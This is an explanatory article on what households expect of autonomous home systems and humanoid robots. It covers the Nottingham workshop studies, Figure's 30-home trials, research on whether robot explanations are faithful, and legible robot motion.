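# What households expect of home robots and other autonomous home systems: accountability, legibility and control

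## Home systems that act on their own and what people expect of them

An autonomous home system is a device or service in the home that senses, decides and acts without an instruction for each action. Examples include learning thermostats, robot vacuum cleaners, services that reorder household supplies, many functions of voice assistants and, more recently, humanoid robots. Researchers in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, have asked what a household would need to count on before letting a machine act unasked. A group at the University of Nottingham answered with four expectations: people want to understand what the system does, they want its behaviour to suit the household, they want it to fit in with what they are doing, and they want to set how much it decides.

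Home systems differ widely in what they decide alone. A learning thermostat such as the Nest predicts when people will be at home and adjusts the heating to match, without anyone approving each change. A robot vacuum picks its route around the furniture and returns to its dock when the battery runs low, though a person has usually set the days and hours. Amazon's Dash Replenishment service lets an appliance order its own supplies with the household's money. A voice assistant mostly waits for a command, but it still has to interpret the words and, if someone asks it to buy coffee, choose which coffee to buy.

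A humanoid robot makes far more choices in carrying out a request, and nobody sees them. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey by the group Grid Robotics, describes a robot asked to bring a red cup to the dining table. An upper layer of software, built around a large general-purpose AI model, splits the request into finding, grasping, carrying and placing. It calls on trained skills for each step, while a lower layer keeps the body stable. After each step, the upper layer checks the camera images against the goal, then continues, tries again, looks from another angle, asks the person or stops. A separate monitor can halt the body immediately if somebody steps into its path.

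The same survey ranks robots by how much work people hand over to them, using breakfast at home as an example. At the lowest level, the robot makes a single movement, such as picking up a bowl. At the next levels it completes a task, then coordinates several tasks, and at the highest it has a standing role, such as being responsible for breakfast. The higher the level, the more a household depends on the robot's judgement about things nobody mentioned. Some makers, including 1X with its NEO humanoid, have also used remote operators to steer their robots, so not everything a home robot does is autonomous.

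### What home robots can do as of December 2026

Until recently, a home robot could usually perform a skill only in the room where it had learned it. In *π0.5* (2025), an account of its own model, the robotics company Physical Intelligence says the field's biggest challenge is generalisation, not dexterity, because every home has different objects in different places.

Adcock (2026), chief executive of the Californian company Figure, wrote in a post on 17 September 2026 that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its humanoid robot to work in them without any new training. The post linked to Figure's write-up, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*, which is named after the AI model that runs the robot. The robot's chores were tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed, and it completed the whole chore in 56% of trials. *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活*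 (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, gives the count as 237 successes in 420 trials and describes the evaluation as blind.

*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an account by Tencent's technology news desk (腾讯科技), describes how Figure graded its robot's housework. To pass, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys when tidying a living room, and when making a bed it had to leave the bedding flat, with the pillows and duvet corners in the top third of the bed. Figure gave no partial credit and counted any safety intervention by a human as a failure.

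The robot succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 56%, when its model had the same design and the same training on the chores but no earlier training on Index, Figure's large collection of data on how people behave. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, stressed that Figure changed only the Index training, so the gain comes from the human data and not from better hardware.

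"Zero-shot" in the write-up's title means that the robot had never encountered these homes, toys, towels or beds. It had trained on all three chores elsewhere, as 腾讯科技 pointed out, so the test does not show that a robot can take on a chore it has never learned in an unfamiliar house. Even the narrower claim, that the robot can do familiar chores in new homes, has critics. According to the title of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), others in the industry say the model does not really generalise. Figure chose the chores, rented the homes and ran the trials itself.

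General-purpose AI models now offer an alternative to training robots on more data. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that within weeks of the release of OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, such models had matched or beaten specially trained robot software on many benchmarks. The survey also notes that trained robot software can still perform worse when the scene or the instruction changes.

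For a household, Figure's failures matter as much as its successes. The robot failed in 183 of the 420 trials, and it is slow. *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (智东西, 2026) puts its time for four towels in Figure's video at more than five minutes. In the same video, the robot misses its grip on the last object in a living room and tries again from another angle without stopping for help. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and dependable household work. That seems right, and people have more to make sense of when a robot often fails and recovers by itself than when it always works. Figure's success criteria did not cover this. Folded towels in the basket counted as a success whether or not a person in the room could have predicted the robot's next move or wanted the towels folded then.

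### The four expectations

A system has computational accountability if people can understand its behaviour from the accounts it gives. An account explains what the system is doing, why, and on whose behalf. Suppose the heating comes on at three in the afternoon with nobody home. The household can make sense of this if the thermostat's app reads "warming the house for 5.30 now, because electricity is cheaper and you asked for lower bills". If the app shows only a rising temperature, people have to guess the reason, and some will suspect a fault.

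Social accountability is the expectation that a system's behaviour will be appropriate to the people and the situation as well as understandable. A house that opens a ground-floor window on a hot day has an obvious reason, but it should not do so while the family is away, because a burglar could get in.

Coordination means fitting a system's actions to what people are doing now and to their routines. For example, a robot vacuum that starts at ten every morning becomes a problem when someone in the household starts working nights and needs to sleep at that hour.

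The Nottingham researchers' idea of control goes well beyond an off switch. It includes granular control, the ability to set how much a system decides for each task. A family might let a grocery service reorder washing powder by itself, have it suggest vegetables, and bar it from suggesting or ordering wine.

These categories overlap. Vacuuming during a phone call is both bad timing and bad manners, and the researchers discussed coordination and control together, since both concern how people's actions and a machine's actions fit around each other. The labels are still useful because different problems need different remedies. For example, a shared calendar would not help someone who cannot tell why the heating is on, nor would a clearer display solve the problem of the open window.

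In ordinary English, an accountable person must answer for what they have done and perhaps make amends. In human–computer interaction, "accountability" usually means, more narrowly, that people can read and interpret what a computer is doing. Either kind of accountability can exist without the other. A robot that knocks over a lamp might explain the accident clearly, and the family would still not know whether the maker, the owner or a remote operator should replace the lamp. The maker might also replace it without anyone learning why it fell. Neither computational accountability, which concerns only the explanation, nor social accountability, which concerns whether the behaviour was fitting, covers liability.

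### Where the four expectations come from

Tommy Nilsson, Andy Crabtree, Joel Fischer and Boriana Koleva published the four expectations in 2019, and they are also the main finding of Nilsson's Nottingham doctoral thesis, *Smart new world* (2020). Much of what people expect of life at home is hard to study because it is so ordinary that they never state it. The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel called such assumptions background expectancies, and observed that people who rely on them all day have little to say when a researcher asks what they are. A questionnaire about smart homes would probably collect opinions about gadgets and miss these assumptions.

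Garfinkel got around this by breaking the expectations and watching what happened. In one well-known exercise, students behaved like polite lodgers in their own family homes. Relatives reacted with bewilderment or anger and demanded explanations, and in doing so they stated rules of family life that nobody had ever spelled out. Sociologists call these exercises breaching experiments, and they work because people who can't make sense of something try to repair the disturbance by explaining how things ought to go.

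The Nottingham group used stories to get this effect without upsetting anyone's household or needing a working system, since much of what they had in mind did not yet exist. They took from a technique called ContraVision the idea of showing people two contrasting versions of the same technology, in this case one idealised and one broken. People shown only a perfect smart home may offer little more than polite approval, while those shown only a broken one may just complain about bugs. Seeing both pushes people to work out what a tolerable home would be like, which requires them to draw on their own sense of how a home runs.

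The stories featured a man called Donald and covered four areas:

- Temperature. The house runs the heating, ventilation and air conditioning, and opens and closes windows by itself. In the broken version the windows seem to open at random.
- Automatic purchases. The house reorders goods as they run out. When this goes wrong, products that Donald never ordered arrive at the door, already paid for.
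- Energy. The house manages its consumption around a fluctuating supply such as solar power, and may shut appliances down to do so.
- Lifestyle monitoring. Sensors follow Donald's health and habits, and the house offers advice about them.

Early drafts of the scenarios contrasted full automation with a house that nags. In one draft, the system determines that Donald's car pollutes too much, sends it to a recycling company overnight and orders a replacement bicycle. The researchers saw that the absurdity could be useful and rebuilt the scenarios around extremes, while colleagues in their laboratory checked that the technology remained feasible.

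They then ran two workshops of about 75 minutes each, with 32 participants in total. Twenty were university staff, who came for a free pizza lunch, and twelve were attendees at the 2016 Mozilla Festival, an event about the open internet, who came because the topic interested them. Each session began with the idealised slides, moved on to the broken ones and ended with an open discussion of questions such as whether people would live in a house like Donald's. At first participants were enthusiastic, and many blamed the failures on technical limits that they expected engineers to remove eventually. They began to object when they pictured the systems in their own homes, with children, visitors and bills. The researchers searched the transcripts for topics that participants had raised and developed themselves.

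### How far the workshops reach

The 32 participants were a small and unusual group of designers, IT professionals, enthusiasts, doctoral students and academics. They probably knew more than most people about how companies make money from connected devices, so it is not surprising that business models came up. The researchers also reported conversations rather than counts, which makes it hard to tell whether the whole group held an expectation or only a few confident speakers voiced it.

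The researchers anticipated this objection and replied that background expectancies are not particular to the individuals who voice them. Following Garfinkel and the philosopher Alfred Schutz, they argued that any competent adult relies on the same common knowledge of everyday life, so a few people can speak for many. The argument has some merit. Readers don't need a national survey to accept that a window should stay shut in an empty house, and their immediate agreement is a small piece of evidence that the expectation is shared.

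But the reply assumes that all competent adults share these expectations, which a sample would have to show. That claim comes from the theory, and workshops with one narrow group had little chance of turning up an exception. Even these participants disagreed with each other. One dismissed Donald's house as unrealistically stupid, and another answered that people in social housing already live with solar panels they never asked for and power that others can switch off. What someone expects of a home may depend a good deal on whether they own it. Two workshops can establish that an expectation exists and that other people find it reasonable, but opinion polls and field trials are needed to find out how common it is and how people weigh it against price and free time.

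Another worry is that the absurd scenarios shaped the responses. A story about windows that open at random will prompt complaints about randomness, and one about a house that disposes of the car will prompt calls for an off switch. The researchers answered that the discussion went well beyond the slides, and it did. For example, one participant imagined a car that refuses to start for a driver who has had a few beers and needs to get a bleeding person to hospital. Still, both sessions moved from the ideal house to the broken one, so participants always began the open discussion with the failures fresh in mind.

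A second study by an overlapping team avoided several of these weaknesses. For *Visions, Values, and Videos* (2020), Nilsson, Fischer and colleagues hired an agency to recruit 28 members of the public, aged 19 to 67, including a factory worker, a delivery driver and a solicitor. They met in six groups of four or five, for two hours each, and watched two animated films about food at home. In the "calm" film, Paul picks a dish on the way home in a self-driving car, a drone brings the ingredients, and a robot cooks while he watches television. In the "engaging" film, Paula gets suggestions for seasonal meals, cycles to a collection point for her groceries, drops her leftovers at a food bank and does her own cooking. Every other group saw the films in reverse order, to cancel out any effect of the order.

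Two researchers coded the transcripts independently and grouped their findings under convenience, trust, privacy and choice. Choice is close to what the earlier study called control. Privacy overlaps with social accountability, since participants worried about who would learn what was in their fridge. Trust fits the four expectations less well than its name suggests, because much of that discussion was about eating food from strangers. Convenience partly overlaps with coordination, since people wanted technology that would fit their habits without making extra work. It also covers whether the system is worth having at all, which the four expectations leave out and which participants treated as a condition for adopting anything.

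Computational accountability has no counterpart among the four themes. One possible reason is that the systems in the films worked as intended, so nobody had a puzzle to solve, as there was with Donald's windows. A less likely one is that the general public cares less about explanations than technologists do. If the first reason is right, the method's findings depend partly on what the stories contain, and the four expectations are better read as things that can matter to a household than as a complete list.

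In both studies, people's opinions changed as they talked. Most of the 28 began with a strong preference for the engaging film, but their views became more mixed as they compared it with their own daily lives. First reactions to a description of a home system are probably a weak guide to what people would think after living with it. All 28 were ethnic British, and Nilsson and colleagues advised caution in applying the findings to other cultures, because values often depend on culture. That advice is in tension with the earlier claim about any competent adult.

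Humanoid robots had only a small part in either study. The 2019 researchers presented them as one possible way for a house and its occupants to communicate, alongside dashboards and voice, and participants generally found them too futuristic. In the 2020 discussions, people liked the idea of a robot's work helping them eat better but rejected the robot as a companion. The four expectations therefore come mainly from discussions of windows, groceries and voices in the kitchen. Most of them apply to humanoids with little change, but a humanoid, unlike a thermostat, moves through rooms where people are standing.

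## Explaining what the system is doing, why and for whom

Participants in the Nottingham workshops wanted an account of an action to cover its motive, its reason and its beneficiary. The motive is what prompts the system to act, such as a bedroom that has become too warm. The reason is why the system chose that action over others. For example, the house might open a window instead of running the air conditioning because the air outside is cooler. The beneficiary is whoever gains, which may be the household, the manufacturer or a supplier the household has never heard of.

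People may accept or reject the same action depending on its motive. Nilsson and colleagues quoted a participant who thought that Donald, the man in their stories, would be happy with a house that saved energy to lower his bills, but might not care for one that did it for the environment. When the house replaced Donald's car, another participant wanted to know whether the recommendation came from a company that Donald paid to service the car or from one with cars to sell. Someone else imagined a house that orders a spare part for a broken washing machine from a supplier whose parts wear out quickly. Donald would know why the house had ordered the part, but not whether the choice of supplier benefited him or the manufacturer.

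A robot's explanation can easily leave out who benefits. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, a 2025 study of the explanations people expect from robots, gives the example of a robot that hangs up wet washing instead of using the tumble dryer, "to save money". That explanation covers the motive and the rejected alternative, but not whose money is saved. In most homes this is obvious, but it would be less obvious if an electricity company had supplied the robot and wanted to cut demand that evening.

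### Timing and depth

The Nottingham researchers concluded that a system should explain an action before or during it. Their evidence on timing is weaker than their evidence on content. They relied partly on a participant's remark that people "would not like that kind of autonomy", but the participant was objecting to a company forcing its latest product on someone attached to the old one. An earlier explanation would not have removed that objection. A better argument is that advance notice gives people time to act. A household that learns of an order an hour before it goes through can cancel it, but an explanation delivered with the parcel can only help with later orders.

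Participants asked for very little detail in explanations. One observed that people already live in houses they don't understand, since few know how a gas boiler works. Another replied that they do understand the thermostat, because it is simple. A person can use a thermostat well knowing only that the heating comes on when the room is colder than the temperature set on the dial. The researchers applied the same standard to autonomous systems, so an explanation doesn't need to cover a system's inner workings.

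Paul Dourish and Graham Button, who worked at Xerox's research laboratories in the 1990s, had argued for showing users more of a system's inner workings. In their example, a person copies files to a folder that turns out to be on a distant computer, and the progress bar stops at 40%. The person cannot tell whether 40% of the files have arrived, whether the computer has only read 40% of them from its own disk, or whether every file is stuck partway. Dourish and Button proposed showing the data flowing through a few staging points between the two disks and marking which point the progress bar measures. The person could then see where the copy had failed and decide what to try next.

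Dourish and Button wanted to expose only some of a system's workings, and their model of file copying left out disk blocks and hardware adaptors. They also held that a system's account of its behaviour should be part of the action and not a commentary on it, a view the Nottingham group adopted. Two of their conditions are important for today's robots. An account has to fit the particular occasion, so a software team cannot write it in advance. It must also be causally connected to the system, so that it changes when the system's behaviour does.

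The disagreement about depth probably comes from the situations each group had in mind. Nobody in the workshops had to repair Donald's house, whereas someone with a half-finished copy has to deal with it. *Evolving Needs in IoT Control and Accountability* (Jakobi, Stevens and colleagues, 2018), a two-year field study of 12 households given do-it-yourself smart-home systems, supports this reading. At first people looked for in-depth information on a web dashboard. Later they relied on phones and ambient displays, which show information in the background of a room, and paid attention only when something was going wrong. The paper concludes that a system should describe itself in socially meaningful terms, such as how events relate to people's activities and routines, and that technical completeness matters less.

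These households had to maintain their own equipment, so they had more use for technical detail than owners of a finished product would, but even they stopped looking at that detail. A sensible design would offer it while people are learning the system and when the system breaks down, and otherwise show no more than the thermostat does.

### A grocery order, explained badly and well

Suppose a service reorders groceries for a family. A notification that reads "Your essentials are on their way! £14.20" would be a poor account of the order. It arrives after the service has spent the money, and nobody can tell from it what is coming, what prompted the order or why it cost more than usual.

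A good explanation would arrive a few hours before the order and might read: "At 6 pm we will order oat milk and washing powder for £14.20. Both should run out by Thursday, and you asked us to keep them in stock. Your usual powder is unavailable, so we chose Brightwash, which can arrive tomorrow. Brightwash pays us 5% of the price. A similar powder that pays us nothing costs 80p less and arrives on Friday. You can change or cancel this order."

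The time and price let the family stop the order before it costs them anything. They can check the reason for the order, that both products will soon run out, and someone who bought milk that morning can correct it. The message also explains why the system chose Brightwash, so they know this is a one-off substitution and can decide to wait for their usual brand.

If the commission put Brightwash at the top of the list, leaving it out of the message would mislead the family, even though every remaining sentence would be true. The price of the alternative matters too, because a family that knows only about the 5% commission can suspect a bias but cannot tell what it costs them. Disclosure gives the family a fair chance to overrule the choice, provided that somebody reads the message, but it does not remove the bias.

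### What people would ask a household robot

The grocery message answers questions before anyone asks them, which requires some idea of what people want to know. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 people recruited online, using 15 videos and seven written scenarios. The videos averaged 35 seconds and showed real robots from companies such as Figure and 1X cooking, folding clothes, tidying bedrooms or feeding a cat. The written scenarios were reports that a robot might leave for someone coming home from work, and a few of them included failures such as a broken plate. Participants wrote down what they would want to ask the robot and rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was that a robot could answer.

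The researchers sorted the questions into 12 categories:

| Category | Share of questions | Example of what people wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the task | 21.4% | The temperature at which the robot cooked the food |
| Abilities | 12.6% | Whether it could work faster |
| Assessment of the task | 10.7% | Whether the food was safe to eat |
| Why | 9.8% | Why it put the eggs in the fridge |
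| State of the home | 8.1% | What ingredients were available |
| Time | 6.5% | How long it took to tidy the room |
| How it knew | 6.4% | How it could tell clean dishes from dirty ones |
| Mental state | 6.2% | Whether it enjoyed the task |
| Potential problems | 6.1% | What it would do if it dropped something |
| How it decided | 5.4% | How it chose what to put in a lunchbox |
| Future actions | 4.3% | Whether it would dry the dishes next |
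| Technical details | 2.7% | How it sees objects |

Questions about potential problems were rare but rated the most important, averaging 4.01. They covered what the robot would do in a difficult situation and how it makes sure that it acts correctly. Why-questions had the second-lowest average, 3.58, just above questions about the robot's mental state at 3.53. These differences are modest. People rated only the questions they had thought of themselves, so the high score for potential problems comes only from people who had thought to ask about them.

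The low rank of why-questions seems to contradict the workshops, where people cared a great deal about motives and reasons. As with the films about food at home, this is probably because little went wrong. The robots in the videos mostly did ordinary chores competently, and the reason for folding a shirt is obvious. People may still want to know how the robot will handle a silk shirt, which an explanation limited to what, why and for whom would not cover.

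None of the 12 categories covers whose interests the robot serves. The closest match is a small group of questions about who can give it orders. The scenarios may again be the reason, since no robot in the videos spent anyone's money. The absence of such questions is therefore weak evidence that households would not ask whose interests a robot serves.

Details of the task made up 36% of the questions people asked about written reports of the robot's work, but only 16% of those about videos, where viewers could see the details for themselves. Someone who comes home to a list of completed chores will probably have more factual questions than someone who was in the room. Novices also asked more about plain facts and less about potential problems than people with experience of robots did. A robot that only answers questions may therefore leave its newest users unaware of the most important problems.

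### Where a robot's account comes from

A robot can explain its behavior using its logs, its planning software or a language model, and many designs combine them. A log is a record of what the robot sensed and did. If someone asks whether the robot switched off the washing machine, software can search the log for the relevant entries and a language model can turn them into a sentence. This method suits questions about the details of a task, which are the largest category in the dataset.

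A robot cannot use its log to answer a question if the log omits the relevant fact. One participant asked whether the dishes had looked rinsed when they went into the dishwasher, and a robot that stored only its own movements could not answer. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without the right data might make up an answer. A complete log can also be wrong, because a robot that mistook a glass for a plastic cup will have recorded a plastic cup. And a log includes the reasons for the robot's actions only if the software that chose those actions also recorded why.

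Planning software works out a series of steps towards a goal, so the robot can state the purpose of each step. For example, it can say that it opened the cupboard because the plan required a plate. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review, describes robots that also have an internal model of cause and effect. Such a robot can consider actions that it could have taken but did not, and can trace an unexpected result to something it saw and disregarded. These explanations are limited to the concepts that the designers built in. If the plan contains a fixed rule to put eggs in the fridge, the robot can cite the rule but can't explain the reason for it.

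*CoRI* (Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of the same name that uses language models to describe the planned movements of robots that touch people. The study used simulated washing and shaving, as well as feeding. The system draws the planned path of the robot's hand onto the camera image, using colours to show speed and force. It divides the path wherever the gripper opens or closes, contact begins or ends, or the hand pauses for more than two seconds. An AI model that can interpret images describes each part, and a second model turns the descriptions into one spoken sentence per part. Each sentence starts before the movement it describes.

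CoRI takes the path in those sentences from the plan, but it receives no information about the task, so it infers the purpose from the picture, such as that a spoon moving towards a mouth means feeding. It also needs the whole path in advance, so it does not work with robots that choose one short movement at a time.

Many of the newer robots run on vision-language-action models, such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5. These are neural networks that take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements. They have no stored list of reasons to look up, although some write out their reasoning in words before they act.

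A stock message such as "optimising comfort" fails Dourish and Button's condition that an account should fit the occasion. A language model can easily meet that condition by writing a new sentence about a particular window on a particular afternoon, but its account may not be causally connected to the system's behaviour.

None of these sources will show who benefits from an action unless somebody adds that information. A camera cannot detect a commission, and a plan to buy washing powder may not include who profits from the purchase. The company has to give the software that writes the explanations access to the terms of its contracts, which it may be reluctant to do.

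### Whether the explanation matches the cause

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, points out that nobody can observe this process directly. Researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary between tasks and models. The thesis calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

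The simplest failure is an explanation that doesn't match what the robot does. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a gap between the plan a robot's model writes and the result of the robot's movements. For example, the written plan might be to pick up a mug while the arm pushes it off the table. A household can see this kind of mismatch, but will find it much harder to spot an explanation that fits the action perfectly but played no part in producing it.

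Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, looked for this problem in self-driving cars. They tested a driving model on 200 samples before and after further training to improve its path. The later version often drove better even where its written reasoning was no better or had become worse. This suggests the driving depended only loosely on the reasoning.

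Foutter and colleagues then trained a second model to check for consistency at each step, from the camera image through the description, justification and decision to the movement. Rewarding the driving model for consistency raised its faithfulness score by 18% compared with training on path accuracy alone. It also made the model respond better to rare situations, which the researchers created by editing images. They stress that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it, because a model can choose its action in some other way and still give a coherent explanation.

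A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on a driving model from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto that writes its reasoning before choosing an action. Replacing the reasoning with text that did not match the scene cut the model's score for choosing the right direction from 72.14% to 11.84%. Keeping the model's own reasoning but reversing direction words at random cut the score to 16.8%. In this task, the written reasoning clearly helped cause the decision.

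The effect was much smaller when the model had to plot a path to a target, where the mismatched reasoning increased the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. The same model can therefore depend heavily on its written reasoning for one kind of decision and hardly at all for another. A home robot's explanation might be a good guide to why it went to the kitchen but a poor one to why it gripped the glass by the rim.

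Lin and colleagues also found that the model did slightly better when it decided first and explained afterwards, scoring 74.5% on directions. On robot manipulation tasks, success rose from 67.1% with reasoning first to 69.2% with the explanation last, compared with 62% for a model with no written reasoning. This gives manufacturers a practical reason to put the explanation last. The explanation could still reach the household before the arm moves, and it could well be accurate, since the same network produces it from the same images. But people who hear "because" will naturally assume that the explanation caused the action, which is impossible if the model decided first.

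Explaining through a display has the same difficulty as explaining in sentences. *LM-X* (2026) presents a robot model that outputs, with every action, estimates of its progress, the event it is working towards and its own uncertainty. These could be useful on a screen, but the paper cautions that a clear prediction of what the robot intends does not show that the intention determined the movement.

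### Whether explanations help people predict the robot

Households can check whether a robot's explanation helps them predict what it does next, even though they can't inspect its neural network. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) formalises this test for language models. An observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a related question. A faithful explanation should improve the prediction. The paper found that models' explanations do improve predictions, which counts against dismissing them all as stories made up afterwards.

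*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gives participants the example of a model whose explanation includes the fact that a television network is Brazilian. A person can expect that model to answer yes when asked whether the network's presenters speak Portuguese. Households could check a robot's explanations in a similar way. If a robot says it put a glass on a high shelf because a toddler is in the house, it should do the same with a knife, and it should use the low shelf when the toddler is away. If it always uses the high shelf, the explanation was wrong, even if it sounded sensible.

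Evidence from people dealing with actual robots is more limited. Wang and colleagues tested CoRI with 16 participants. Each completed 18 trials, in which the robot spoke CoRI's sentences, spoke scripted ones such as "I'm moving towards your wrist", or did not speak. Participants felt more confident about predicting the robot's next action with CoRI than with either alternative, and rated it higher for making clear what they should do.

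The study recorded people's confidence in their predictions but did not check whether the predictions were right, so a fluent but false explanation might have earned similar ratings. The confidence was probably justified here, because a separate automatic check found that CoRI's sentences agreed closely with written descriptions of the planned movements. The study did not measure trust or comfort, and its sessions could not show whether people would still want a sentence for every movement after a month.

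### Explaining only on request or on surprise

Households probably would not want a robot to explain everything it does. A robot that announced every grasp while it cleared the table would be tiresome within a day, and the 12 households in the two-year study lost interest in routine information without any prompting. This is a good objection to constant explanation, but not to explanation in general.

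One remedy is for the robot to keep a record and explain its actions only when asked. That works for a towel on the wrong shelf, but it works badly for anything people cannot undo. One participant in the dataset asked why the robot had thrown away the milk immediately instead of asking first, when it was too late for an explanation to help. People also have to notice that something has happened before they can ask about it.

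Another remedy is to explain only what is likely to surprise people. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) sets out a method for robots whose software explicitly represents their beliefs, goals and current plans. The method assumes that people expect an action if it follows directly from their order, if it usually goes with the action before or after it, or if they have seen the sequence before. Someone who asks for a clean kitchen expects the robot to go to the kitchen, and someone who sees it open a door expects it to go through. When the robot adopts a new plan, it checks each pair of consecutive actions against a list of expected pairs. If a pair is not on the list, the robot gives an explanation just before the action, including the circumstances that led to it, and then adds the pair so that it does not repeat the explanation.

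The timing matches what the workshop participants wanted, and the robot becomes quieter as people get used to it. Its weak point is estimating what people know. One person may have heard an explanation while the rest of the family was out, and a guest will have heard none. A household would need a separate list of what each person knows, or at least an easy way to ask the robot to explain itself again.

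Households also can't reliably tell whose interest an action serves by whether it surprises them. If a service has bought the same washing powder for a year, another order looks routine even if the supplier began paying the service a commission last week. The system should send a brief message before any purchase or other action that is hard to reverse, however routine it looks, and include any change in who profits.

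## Movements and signals that show what a robot will do next

A spoken explanation often takes longer than the movement it describes. Suppose a person and a robot are clearing a table, and the robot's hand moves towards two side-by-side cups. The person wants one of them and has perhaps a second to decide whether to reach for it or wait. "I'm taking the blue cup to the dishwasher" takes about two seconds to say. People instead watch the hand and infer what the robot will do from where the hand seems to be going, whether or not anyone designed the movement to show this.

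### Predictable and legible motion

A robot that moves as people expect may not make its purpose clear. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that predictability and legibility are separate properties and can conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what a watcher who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if a watcher who does not know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently.

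Suppose a robot is reaching for the left of two cups on a table. A person who knows its goal will expect its hand to move straight there. Someone who doesn't know the goal learns little from a straight path until the end, because most of it is almost the same as a straight path to the right cup. A hand that first swings out to the left looks slightly odd but rules out the right cup early. With only one cup on the table, the straight path would be both predictable and legible.

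In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) compared the difference between legible and predictable motion to handwriting. People write clearly when somebody else has to read it, but use their usual scrawl in a diary. A friend who opened the diary would expect the scrawl, even if it was hard to read.

### The watcher's guess as a formula

Dragan and Srinivasa modelled the watcher as someone who expects the robot to move efficiently. Each path has a cost, which could be its length. For each possible goal, the watcher considers how much longer the path seen so far makes the trip to that goal. This excess cost is the cost of the path so far, plus the cheapest way to finish from here, minus the cheapest way to make the whole trip from the start. The watcher's probability for a goal G is then

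P(G, given the path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−excess cost of G)

where P(G) is the prior, meaning how likely the watcher thought the goal was before the robot moved. Dividing each result by the total for all the goals makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the watcher initially considers the two cups equally likely targets. The robot's hand swings left, which adds an excess cost of 0.2 for the left cup and 1.0 for the right one. Since exp(−0.2) is about 0.82 and exp(−1.0) is about 0.37, the probability of the left cup is 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.37), or about 0.69. If the hand had started straight ahead, with the same excess cost for both cups, the probability would have stayed at 0.5.

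A robot has less need to exaggerate its movements when it is carrying out a clear request than when it is tidying up on its own initiative, because the person already has a good idea of what it will do. If the person has just asked for the left cup to be washed and starts with a prior of 0.8 that the robot will reach for it, the straight start leaves that probability at 0.8 and the swing raises it to 0.90.

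The legibility score of a whole path is the average probability of the true goal along the way, with more weight on the early part, when the information is most useful. One simple weight is the time left until the robot arrives. These invented figures show the calculation for a reach of four seconds, taking the probability and the weight at the middle of each second:

| Second | Weight | Probability of the true goal, straight path | Probability of the true goal, curved path |
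|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Second | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Third | 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The straight path scores 0.57 and the curved path 0.81, but the difference can be much smaller with a real robot. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments, a robot arm's two paths scored 0.63 and 0.67.

### How much exaggeration helps

In that experiment, 432 online participants watched a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reach for one of two objects that were close together. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, the legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have earned about 2.5. The effect was real but small, and the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation between people.

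Other participants rated how well each path matched the one they had imagined. The straight path matched better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. Five more people were asked how they expected HERB to move, and they gave five different answers. One thought its big hand would knock over the other object if it went straight, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. The formula depends on knowing which movements the watcher considers efficient, and people who have never lived with a humanoid may have no settled idea of what is efficient for one.

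Exaggeration can also go too far. According to the formula, the further the robot swings from the other cup, the clearer its goal becomes, but a person watching eventually wonders whether the robot is broken. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how inefficient the path could be and tested seven versions of the dot's movement, from straight to extreme, on 320 people. Legibility rose with exaggeration at first and then levelled off.

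The most extreme path did no worse than the moderate one on this measure, apparently because most viewers either answered immediately or waited until the end. The researchers then showed 90 people only the first half of a path. Those who saw the extreme version were less confident about the goal than those who saw the moderate one, and more likely to think the dot was heading for neither object.

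### What the detour costs in time

In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of the detour on a real robot arm. They studied shared control, in which a person steers the arm while software predicts what the person wants and helps. People with motor impairments could use such an arm to pick up a tissue or feed themselves. Users cannot see the software's prediction, so they don't know whether it is safe to let go of the controls. Liu and colleagues used legible motion to reveal the prediction.

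Fifteen people used a game controller to steer a robot arm to one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. Each made five reaches with ordinary help, which took the direct path, and five with legible help. Reaches took 12% longer on average with legible help (11.13 seconds, compared with 9.91), but participants put 27% less effort into steering and rated the arm's behaviour as more intuitive (8.3 out of 10, compared with 5.1).

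An exaggerated movement that takes an extra 1.2 seconds is worthwhile if it spares someone who tires easily a reach. Over 200 of the robot's own reaches, it would add four minutes to tidying a kitchen, with no benefit if the room is empty. A home robot should probably exaggerate its movements only when somebody is nearby and its goal is in doubt.

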